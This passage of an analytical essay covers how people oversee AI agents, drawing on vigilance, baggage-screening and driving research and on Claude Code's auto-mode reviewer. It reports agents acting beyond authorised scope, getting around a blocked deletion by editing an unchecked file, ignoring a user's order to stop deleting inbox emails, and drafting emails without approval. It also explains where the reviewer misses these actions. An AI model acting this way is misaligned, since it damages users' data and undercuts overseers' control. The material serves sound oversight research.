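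Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites a study (n = 373) in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, which examines the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

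Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to AI agents, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft, and planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. One group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

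People who examined the plan's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who did the "what if" exercise accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically reliable, but neither group differed reliably from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that either exercise works better than leaving people alone.

The study's adjusted figures also conflict with its raw ones. A statistical model that allowed for differences between people and tasks estimated that the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging a plan correctly, although that group had the highest raw accuracy. The model reverses the raw order of all four groups. It also estimates that people did better on the faulty plans, where their raw accuracy was lower. Ghosh and colleagues describe the model's ranking as consistent with the raw one, so they may have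 coded the outcome backwards. Until someone clears this up, the study is weak evidence for applying cognitive forcing to an agent's plans.

Separate interviews with 12 people give a better idea of how forcing might help. The forcing questions often sent participants back to source material they had skipped. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it, then realised that the plan assumed the AI had information the task didn't provide. The same kind of question might have helped the owner of the small firm. If her agent had asked what had to be true for the payment to be correct, she might have answered that the supplier must really have changed banks, and that her only evidence was an email.

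But she would soon stop thinking about the question if it came with every payment. Participants spent between 15 minutes and an hour on these experiments, so the results don't show whether forcing still works after six months. Forcing also takes time, and if hers is worth €60 an hour, a 30-second wait costs €0.50. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent and forcing raises her chance of stopping it by 19 percentage points, as in the meal experiment, the wait is worth €1.60 on an €8,400 payment but only €0.04 on a €200 one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

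### Planting threats among the luggage

Airport baggage screeners have a problem like the owner's, since nearly every bag is harmless. Rare targets are hard to find even when people are looking for them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

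Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which a computer inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately tells her whether it was planted. If it was, she checks the image again without it; otherwise, someone searches the bag.

The planted threat images are supposed to help screeners stay attentive and detect real threats. They make threats appear more often, so screeners expect them and need less evidence before reporting one. They also give screeners regular feedback, which helped observers in the vigilance experiments and which real threats are too rare to provide.

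Experiments support the effect on expectations. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search experiments, describes studies in which people got a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. The burst made them readier to report a target, and the change lasted into the next long stretch. In another study, researchers falsely told people that they had missed targets, which also made them readier to report one and helped them find more. An agent could also invent mistakes that its user hadn't made, but she would have good reason to stop believing the agent once she found out.

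The largest study of planted threats, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), covers 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images over four years at one European airport. The system put a threat into 2.9% of bag images. The researchers compared screeners' scores on the planted images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

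The scores are therefore a valid guide to which screeners detect threats well, but they overstate how well all of them do. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. The study also doesn't show how much the planted images improved detection, because it had no comparison group without them. Adding a second person may help as much as planting images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which each image gets a second check.

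Some planted images also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 of them. They judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the computer had put the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had put the threat in a bag. Screeners who learn to look for these flaws could score well on the tests without getting better at finding real weapons.

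### Planting errors among an agent's requests

A similar system for AI agents would occasionally show the user a fake approval prompt, such as a payment to a regular supplier with a changed account number. If she refused it, she would learn that she had caught a test. If she allowed it, no money would move, and the screen would show her what she had missed. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers worked much like this, except that each tester saw only one planted command.

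The matching rule from vigilance research, which assumes that people report a problem about as often as they expect one, can be used to roughly estimate the gain from planted tests. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, an attentive user with a sensitivity of 2 would catch 13% of the harmful ones. If planted tests raised the share of harmful prompts to 3%, she would catch about 45%. But the tests would make her more suspicious without making her better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, so she would also refuse about one harmless prompt in 60, compared with one in 1,100 before. At forty prompts a day, that is two needless refusals every three days instead of about one a month.

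Feedback might also improve users' ability to find defects. Participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. But few users would put up with an agent that tested them as often as that experiment did.

Planted tests could also backfire:

- The user may come to think that bad prompts are only tests. Approving a test does no harm, so an approval she isn't sure about starts to feel safe. Baggage screeners can make a related mistake, according to Buser and colleagues, who warn that a screener may assume a bag is harmless once the system has told her that it contains no planted threat.
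- Tests cover only the dangers their designers thought of. Bahner's spacecraft students learned to watch for the kind of failure they had met in training, but not for another kind. A user who gets good at spotting changed account numbers may still miss an invoice for goods that never arrived.
- If the software that plants tests has a fault, it could carry out a harmful action that was supposed to be fake.

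A short practice session, which might take five minutes, would avoid some of this. Before the week's payments, the agent could show the owner ten invoices, tell her that several were forged, and give her the answers at the end. She would know that every later prompt was real, and the experiments with bursts of frequent targets suggest that she would stay ready to object for a while. The effect may not last all week, since the experiments measured it over later blocks of the same kind of search.

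### Checking that someone is watching

Train drivers have worked with attention checks for decades. In many cabs, a light or buzzer comes on if the driver hasn't touched a control for about a minute, and the train brakes automatically unless she responds. An older device, the dead man's pedal, stops the train when the driver's foot comes off it, but pressure on a pedal is only a rough sign that someone is driving. At Waterfall in New South Wales in 2003, a driver apparently had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs held the pedal down. The train derailed at high speed and seven people died.

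Such checks can restore only attention, the first step in an override. They also require a sign of attention that a machine can measure, such as the pressure on the steering wheel that many cars use, and people can learn to produce the sign without paying attention. Nordhoff cites research in which some Tesla drivers deliberately manipulated the wheel to appear attentive. Her own interviewees said the system switched itself off when it detected that they weren't watching, and also when they accidentally put the wrong amount of force on the wheel.

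A camera that follows the driver's eyes is harder to fool, and European rules increasingly rely on such checks. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires all new cars from 7 July 2026 to be able to warn a distracted driver. UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that steer a car and control its speed under the driver's supervision. It requires them to check that the driver is engaged, give increasingly urgent warnings if she isn't, and stop the car if she still doesn't respond.

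Keeping a driver's eyes on the road doesn't ensure that she will respond to a hazard. In a test-track study by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, people supervised a highly reliable car and got a reminder when they looked away for too long. More than a quarter still hit an obstacle they were looking at, mostly because they expected the car to act.

Attention checks can still help people who would know what to do if they were looking. Every driver in that experiment got the reminders, and some might have done worse without them. The Uber operator in Tempe spent a third of the drive looking down at her phone, and a camera that stopped the car after a few seconds of this would have addressed the most important failure in her case.

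OpenAI's "watch mode" checks that the user is paying attention by requiring her to supervise its agent on certain websites. Interrupting an agent is much safer than interrupting a car, since most tasks can wait until the user comes back. Tracking her eyes with a camera would probably add little, because in an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, eye tracking didn't consistently show who had caught a defect.

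A more useful check would require information the user can know only by reading the prompt. For example, before paying a supplier, the agent could ask her to type the last four digits of the new account number. This would take about five seconds and prove that she had looked at the number, but not that she had compared it with the old one. A better question would be whether the supplier's bank details had changed since the last payment.

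### Taking back some of the work

Another approach is to hand the task back to the person now and then. Adaptive automation does this during the work, either on a schedule or when her performance drops. This might restore her ability to detect and understand problems, because people who have just done a task themselves know what normal looks like.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996, in an experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite in support of rotation. In a flight simulation like the one in the earlier complacency experiments, participants at first rarely noticed when the automation managing the gauges failed. Some participants then took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more failures than those who hadn't taken over, and the improvement lasted for the rest of the session. The experiment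 can't show how long the effect would last in a job.

For the owner, this could mean that the agent leaves one invoice in twenty for her to pay by hand. If it handles forty a week and each takes her five minutes, this would take her about ten minutes a week. Looking up the account number in the supplier's records would keep her familiar with what a genuine invoice looks like and slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The agent should pick these invoices at random, because if it handed over only the difficult ones, she would never see an ordinary one.

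Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly practice the underlying task without AI. This makes the most sense for a job the person may have to take over, such as the database move that a programmer stopped after 4,000 records. For tasks people will never need to do themselves, the time would be better spent checking the agent's work.

### Breaks and rotation

Breaks are supposed to keep people attentive. Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour's rest, and European rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes at the X-ray screen before they take a break or change tasks. Studies of screeners suggest the exact limit matters less than the pace of work.

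In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners did a simulated baggage task for an hour, either with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes or with no breaks. Performance didn't decline in either group. The breaks made people feel less distressed but did not help them find more threats.

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) then tested longer sessions at a working airport. Over four months, 22 screeners could stay at the screen for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. The first group's hit rate, the share of planted threats they caught, held steady over time when the workload was low or average. It fell only when bags came quickly, and the screeners then also spent less time on each image. The paper also summarises an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez, which found the same pattern at another airport. When screeners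 there had to check more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

The four-month study probably makes long sessions look somewhat safer than they are. Its participants could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so the data from later minutes came mostly from people who still felt fresh. Screeners also get planted threats and immediate feedback throughout their shift, which may be why their performance declines less than that of Mackworth's observers.

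The workload finding is the more useful one for designing agents. A programmer whose agent sends her six requests a minute is working faster than the pace at which trained screeners' performance began to decline, and a command can take longer to understand than a bag takes to check. Slowing the requests down would probably help her more than a break after twenty minutes.

Rotation passes the work to someone fresh. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it, and splitting long or high-stakes jobs into shifts. This takes staff time and requires a handover at each change, when the new person has to learn what the agent has been doing. Rotation is practical for a company with ten reviewers but not for the small firm's owner, who has nobody to hand over to.

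### What has been tested and what hasn't

Mitchell and colleagues mark two designs in their inventory as new proposals. The others have earlier sources, but a source is not the same as a test, and much of the testing took place with screeners, pilots or students who had no AI agent. Sorted by the evidence, the designs look like this:

| Design | Step it mainly repairs | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
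| Cognitive forcing | Detect, understand | Clear gain against wrong advice in one experiment, mixed results since. No reliable gain over a control group on AI plans | Time, and some good advice rejected |
| Planted errors | Attend, detect | Scores predict success in covert airport tests. Experiments support the effect on expectations | Needless refusals, and tests to keep realistic |
| Attention checks | Attend | They can keep eyes forward, but many drivers watching the road still hit an obstacle | False alarms and loss of privacy |
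| Returning manual work | Detect, understand | Gain in a short flight simulation | Some of the time the agent saves |
| Breaks | Attend | Strong effect in Mackworth's experiment, little or none among screeners at a normal pace | Staff time |
| Checking whether a reviewer asks for more evidence when the stakes rise | Attend | New proposal | Monitoring of the reviewer |
| Checking whether an agent's style changes as its user tires | Understand | New proposal | Monitoring of both |

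None of these designs does much to help the person act in time. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors don't rely on the overseer's judgment at the moment of decision, so they keep working as that judgment gets worse. Cognitive forcing is weaker in this respect because it depends more on the user's cooperation, and a tired user can type any answer that dismisses the question.

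The inventory also recommends that the person who approves an agent's work should not be someone who benefits from its approval. The software maintainer who refused an AI agent's malicious code met this condition, since he or she wasn't waiting for the result. The recommendation rules out most ordinary users, who approve an agent's work because they want it done.

### Surveillance and gaming

Most of these designs involve monitoring the person who oversees the machine. Mitchell and colleagues accept that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. Airports already monitor their security screeners in a similar way. In the EU, screeners whose scores on planted images fall below a threshold must have extra training, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

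Such consequences are fair only if the scores are precise enough. In the 2025 study by Buser's team, a screener needed to see about 100 planted images before 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected differences in skill rather than luck. The researchers recommend at least 80% before a score has consequences. By the last six months of the study, most screeners were doing so well that it would have taken 324 images to reach that level, and 82% of them had seen fewer.

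An agent's user would take even longer to produce a meaningful score. If she saw forty prompts a day and 3% were planted tests, she would need about 83 working days to see 100 tests. The owner's two hundred prompts since the spring would have included six. Those six could still remind her that bad payments exist, but they are too few to judge whether she is careful.

The privacy objection is therefore strongest against using the results to judge individuals. A company could show each employee her own results and let managers see only the average for a large team, which would still show whether human review was working. It could also choose tests that collect less data, such as planted errors, which record one answer to one prompt, instead of a camera that records a face all day. For private users, the company that sells the agent would hold the results, and in a dispute over a lost payment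 it could point out that the customer had failed most of her tests. Keeping the results on her own device would prevent that.

The other objection is that people will learn to produce whatever the system measures. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They suggest tracking, among other signs, whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same. This is a reasonable warning sign as long as nobody is trying to beat it, but reviewers who know that ten seconds counts as careful can wait ten seconds before clicking.

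Some measures of attention are much harder to fake than others. A driver can fake pressure on the wheel with a weight, and she can keep her eyes on the road while thinking about dinner. But if planted errors look exactly like real ones, the easiest way to catch them is to check the agent's work properly, even for a user who only wants to pass the test. That is a strong reason to prefer planted errors to cameras and timers, and to spend money on making them realistic.

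Even a realistic test is easy to beat if it counts only the errors a person catches, because someone who refuses everything scores 100%. The planted images in the 2025 study had this weakness because they measured hits and misses but not false alarms. Other airport systems mix in complete images of harmless bags and count how often screeners wrongly reject them. An agent could do the same with ordinary requests already known to be safe.

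## Designs that need less of the user's attention

Forced pauses, planted errors and attention checks are all meant to get more attention from a user who delegated the work to save attention. Other designs are meant for a user who will rarely look. She makes fewer and larger decisions, has longer to reverse a bad action, or has software check the agent in her place. These designs all take some decisions away from her, so it matters which ones she keeps.

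### Three prompts instead of two hundred

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, three of which can't be undone, and its user is willing to spend ten minutes a day on approvals. She has three seconds for each decision if the agent asks about every action, but over three minutes if it asks only about the three that can't be undone.

Harmful requests also make up a larger share of what she sees. If one irreversible action every 50 working days is harmful, it is one of 10,000 prompts when the agent asks about everything, and one of 150 when it asks about three a day. The table applies the matching rule from vigilance research, in which people report problems about as often as they expect them, to a user with a sensitivity of 2:

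| | Asks about all 200 | Asks about the 3 irreversible actions | Asks about those 3 and 17 others by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each prompt | 3 seconds | 200 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Harmful prompts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harmful actions she catches | 4% | 28% | 13% |

The last column matters because software has to decide which actions to ask about. If it wrongly flags 8.5% of the 197 reversible actions, it adds 17 prompts a day and more than halves the share of harmful actions she catches. Occasionally missing an irreversible action reduces that share less. If the software missed one in ten, the share would fall from 28% to 25%.

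But fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven overreached, for example by reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group saw a prompt for every action. Another saw prompts only for ten actions that a model had picked out, including all seven that overreached. A third wrote rules in advance.

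| | Asked about everything | Asked about the model's 10 | Asked according to own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Share of the 7 excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about those actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The model flagged every excessive action, and people still approved nearly half of them. Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, because a user can reasonably decide at the prompt that she wants something she hadn't asked for. Most people in every group, for example, let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The session was also too short to test the main advantage of fewer prompts, because eighteen requests in two minutes don't tire people the way forty a day for six months would.

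### Limits set in advance

People in Yan's third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They approved more of the excessive actions than people in the other groups did.

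That result is tentative because random assignment had ended before 19 of the 35 people in this group joined, although the 16 who joined earlier showed a similar gap. The approval rates are also hard to compare, because "never" rules had already removed some of the actions people would have refused. But this can't explain why the group blocked fewer excessive actions overall, since the total includes the ones that "never" rules stopped. The group may have blocked fewer because writing rules made people feel protected. Participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

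An "ask" rule postpones the decision to a moment when the user may be less attentive. This was clearest for private information, where "never" would have blocked two excessive actions and nothing useful. Ten of the 35 people chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was understandable because they didn't know what the agent would request.

Limits work much better when they are specific. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files. The requests often left out whose jobs or files the agent could touch. Claude Code made changes outside the permitted scope in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. When the researchers added a sentence to each request naming the permitted environment, owner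 and part of the project, none of the agents even proposed an action outside that scope.

The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, while a real user might forget the restriction that matters. But writing one sentence at the start takes less effort than reviewing every deletion, and she writes it while she is thinking about the task.

Software can also narrow an agent's permissions automatically by predicting what each task will need, but the prediction is sometimes too strict. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), one model removed at least one necessary permission in 11% of tasks and another did so in 21%. At those rates, a user who gives an agent twenty tasks a day would see two to four of them fail or require her to grant a permission, and she may respond by switching the limits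 off.

Spending limits are simpler because they don't depend on anyone recognising a bad action. If the owner of the small firm lets her agent pay out at most €500 a day without asking and checks her account every seven days, a thief can take at most €3,500 before she looks:

largest loss = daily limit × days between checks

The forged payment of €8,400 would have exceeded the limit and triggered a prompt. Because she would see few prompts, she would be more likely to read this one, but she could still approve the payment. A thief who knew the limit could avoid the prompt by sending several smaller invoices.

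Approving a plan lets the user set several limits at once. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude in the older version of the browser assistant lists the websites it wants to use and its approach. The user can change this plan before approving it, and Claude then works within it, asking again before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. The newer version has no plan to approve. By default, an automated reviewer checks Claude's actions, and in manual mode Claude asks the user before each one. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, so the newer version removes the decision that people seem most willing to think about.

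### Undo, delay and expiry

A reversal window can help an inattentive user because she only has to look before it closes. If she checks her account every Friday and a bad payment is equally likely on any day, she sees one bad payment in seven in time with a one-day window and all of them with a seven-day window. If she recognises 40% of the bad payments she sees in time, she recovers about 6% of all bad payments with the one-day window and 40% with the seven-day window.

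Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel, and a chance to undo the action afterwards. The countdown helps someone who is at the screen, but for the owner on the phone it amounts to automatic approval. The chance to undo would help her, provided it lasts until she next checks.

Some harms have no useful undo:

- *Disclosed secrets.* A user can replace a leaked password, but not a leaked diagnosis or address. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, cite a Guardian report that Meta's Muse agent gave out a user's home address without permission, and a buyer came to his house.
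- *Payments.* A bank may be able to recall a transfer at first, but a thief will try to move the money before then. Holding the payment beforehand is safer than trying to recover it.
- *Physical acts.* Once a courier has collected a parcel or a machine has cut a part, someone can only repair or compensate for the result.

For these actions, the delay has to come before the action. The owner's agent could hold every payment to a new account for seven days and show it in her Friday summary, though it would sometimes pay an honest supplier late. She would decide once which payments can wait, and then decide each week whether any held payments looked wrong.

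Staging keeps an agent's changes separate until someone accepts them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system in which an automated approver checks a coding agent's commands. The system rolls back any command the approver blocks and gives the agent the reason. In other designs, the user makes a single decision to accept or reject the final result, but a result with 200 changes may be no easier to check than 200 approval prompts. Staging also can't take back an email that the agent has already sent through an outside service.

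If an agent's authority expires unless the user renews it, an agent she has forgotten will eventually lose that authority. For example, an agent might lose access to her payment account every 90 days unless she renews it. She would then make four decisions a year, and could base each on a summary of what the agent paid and to whom. If she had to renew access daily, she would click through the prompts without reading them. With any interval, access can expire while she is on holiday and bills are due.

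Few systems make it easy even to withdraw a permission. Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. They also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, new sessions started without the folder permissions from earlier ones. But an old session kept its permissions, and the researchers found no way to revoke them within the app.

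### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Automated reviewers take over the checking itself. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, an action goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules come first. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files and applies the user's own rules, which can block an action, allow it or require a prompt. It sets aside rules so broad that they would allow almost any command.
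2. Most edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review, because programmers normally keep earlier versions of those files.
3. A separate model reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands and connections to outside services. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or most of the material the agent has read, which might contain hidden instructions.
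4. A fast first check decides whether the action looks suspicious. If it does, the reviewer reasons through the case before allowing or blocking the action.
5. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach.
6. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, control returns to the user through ordinary prompts. If nobody is there to answer because the agent is running without a user interface, the program stops.

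The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for what to block, including irreversible deletion, disabling security logs and changing shared systems without review. It is supposed to block some actions even if the user asks for them, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. Anthropic says a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

The two-stage check trades safety for fewer interruptions. In Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation, the fast check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process reduced this to 0.4%. But the full process missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, compared with 6.6% for the fast check alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" some proposed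 changes, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

### Better than manual approval, and still often wrong

Anthropic's strongest evidence from actual use is still its comparison of flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the severity, counting something like deleting rows from a live database as serious, and the rate was lower with auto mode at every level of severity.

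Users chose their own mode, which limits this comparison, and the result also depends on how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have had a higher rate of serious harm across all sessions, at least among the cases those systems caught. Publishing the flagging rates would show whether it did.

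Outside testing led to a clearer improvement. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, including whether a destination for code was public or private. The reviewer went from missing 12% of all the attacks to missing 7%. Some of these attacks had guided the changes, but the reviewer also improved on a set Anthropic never saw. In that set, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

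Trajectory Labs, a testing company, separately made 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's agents with hidden instructions, and none succeeded with auto mode on. But the success rate averaged only 0.09% with all permission checks off. The models themselves provided nearly all of the measured protection, so the test shows little about how much auto mode adds.

Independent tests of ambiguous requests produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that made the user's aim clear but not which files or systems the agent could change. Auto mode let through about four-fifths of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized, partly because it exempts files inside the project from review. When agents couldn't use the normal command for a deletion, they often got the same result by editing a file that no reviewer checked. Among the actions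 it did see, the reviewer missed about 70% of the unauthorized ones and wrongly blocked nearly a third of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to differences in the kind of work tested, which is reasonable, since they designed their requests to be ambiguous.

Yang and colleagues used the same tasks with newer versions in November and found why many of the misses happen. In 132 of 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rule and resubmitted the same actions, all three reviewers improved:

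| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions missed, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Out-of-scope actions missed, scope stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Permitted actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Permitted actions blocked, scope stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Claude Code's figures come from only 24 out-of-scope actions, and its reviewer's results varied. It missed 10, 13 and 16 of them in three runs of the original requests. More capable reviewers didn't consistently help, because a model can't enforce a limit it doesn't know about.

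Stating the limit didn't always make it binding, either. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and moderately risky but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A user who says "only my files" presumably doesn't want the agent to delete a colleague's file just because someone could restore it.

Anthropic's published safety figures cover only Claude Code, although in October 2026 it announced auto mode as the default for most of its other apps too. Those apps have some firm limits. In Chrome, for example, Claude may not make purchases or permanently delete files in any mode, and it must ask before entering sensitive information on a website. These limits should prevent many of the worst mistakes, but they don't show how well the reviewer judges actions such as sending a client a badly worded email.

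### Agents that stop and ask

An agent could also notice when it needs the user and ask her. This suits an inattentive user, because the agent chooses the moment and can explain what it doesn't know. Asking is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × L > c

where q is the agent's confidence that it has understood her correctly, L the loss if it hasn't, and c the cost of interrupting her. Suppose an agent is 90% sure which of two computing jobs she wants to cancel. If cancelling the wrong one would waste €200 of work, a question is worth up to €20 of her time. At 99.9% confidence, it is worth 20 cents.

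The calculation works only if the agent's confidence is justified, but the invoice agent was fully confident that the forged message was genuine. The agents in the experiment by Yang and colleagues rarely overstepped when a request named its targets. But when they had to work out the targets from a broad description, which is when a question would have helped most, 31% to 75% of requests led to an out-of-scope proposal, depending on the agent.

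There is little evidence on how often agents ask users questions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents working under written rules, found that Claude Code asked a person in 11 of 180 steps, or 6%. That could be too often or too rarely, depending on how many steps were unclear. On Reddit, users complain more about agents that failed to ask before serious actions than about needless questions.

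Auto mode, by contrast, encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions unless the user's instructions specifically call for them, according to Anthropic's documentation. This makes sense for overnight work, when a question at midnight would stop the work for eight hours. But the user then gets fewer questions as well as fewer permission prompts, and the agent is more likely to act on a guess about what she meant.

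Telling an agent to ask first doesn't guarantee that it will. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Permission rules are safer. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule still produces a prompt in auto mode, and a "deny" rule blocks the action in every mode.

### Who sets the limits?

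The main objection to automated review is that it replaces the user's control instead of supporting it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes Claude as making permission decisions "on your behalf". The same company usually supplies the agent, the reviewer and the reviewer's rules, and the user doesn't see most of the decisions. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend to give users a choice between constant prompts and an automated reviewer that is hard to inspect or adjust.

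One answer is that many users have little control left for auto mode to replace, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that its reviewer blocked. This is a good argument that auto mode protects users better than carelessly approving commands does, but it doesn't show that users keep control.

A better answer is that the user still sets the limits and the reviewer only applies them. Some people use auto mode this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a manager at Garner Health who configured it not to approve messages to other people, and a Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode and checks each step when he works on live systems. Both decide in advance where their own judgment matters most. But they are technical professionals whom Anthropic chose to feature on its blog, so they may not be typical users.

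Most users probably do much less. Interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode by default on every plan, and new users learn about it from a notice. Vonk had already chosen auto mode himself, but he points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also covers people who never thought about which mode to use. Anthropic has set nearly all the standing limits for those people.

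Claude Code's users do change their settings, but often to remove checks, as their many standing permissions for shell commands show. Anthropic's figures don't show how many had written a rule that blocks something or adjusted what the reviewer treats as dangerous. Yan's participants had to set rules before they could start, and only 16 of their 140 rules were firm refusals.

A setting may also do less than its name suggests. When Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", it sometimes classed an action as acceptable and created an email draft without their approval. The only way they found to prevent this was to remove its access to the tool. Companies change these products often, so the behaviour may be different now.

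Users therefore set the limits themselves when they write specific rules in software that enforces them. If a user keeps the defaults, the company's limits may prevent a great deal of harm, but they reflect the company's judgment of what most customers would accept. They can't account for her own habits, such as always phoning a supplier before paying into its new account.

She does set one limit every time she uses the agent, because the reviewer uses her request to decide what she has authorised. The experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that one precise sentence can add a lot, but that ordinary requests often leave it out. An agent could ask for that sentence before it starts, for example "Should I delete only your files, or the whole team's?" She would answer one question while the task was still on her mind, without opening the settings.

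## What the right is worth when nobody uses it, and who answers for failures

A user who never checks her agent can still be safe, if the agent rarely errs and has good limits. But being safe is different from being in control, and a sceptic can argue that her override right gives her no control at all:

1. A person controls an action only if she has a real chance of noticing it and changing it.
2. People who delegate out of habit have no real chance of noticing and changing what their agents do.
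3. Their right to override an agent therefore doesn't give them control over what it does.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

### Testing the premises

A "real chance" could mean that a person is able to notice and change the action, or that she is reasonably likely to. The owner of the small firm was able to, because the new account number was on her screen and the agent would have waited as long as she needed. But she was unlikely to do it. In the earlier illustration she would stop about one harmful payment in nine, and Anthropic's paid testers blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts.

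A theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza helps to choose between the two meanings. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), a person has the relevant kind of control only if the process that led to her action would respond to strong reasons to act differently in a wide enough range of circumstances. The owner clicked out of habit. If she would also have clicked "allow" on a payment of €84,000, or on one to a stranger, the habit did not respond to reasons, and her ability to refuse gave her no control over the payment she allowed.

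The second premise therefore holds when people click through prompts, but not in everything they do. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so they evidently respond to what a plan contains.

The first premise is too strict. An owner who caps her agent's payments at €500 a day affects payments she will never notice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that people can control an outcome from a distance and through technology, without being its immediate cause. A better premise would be that control requires a real chance to affect the action, either when it happens or by setting a limit beforehand.

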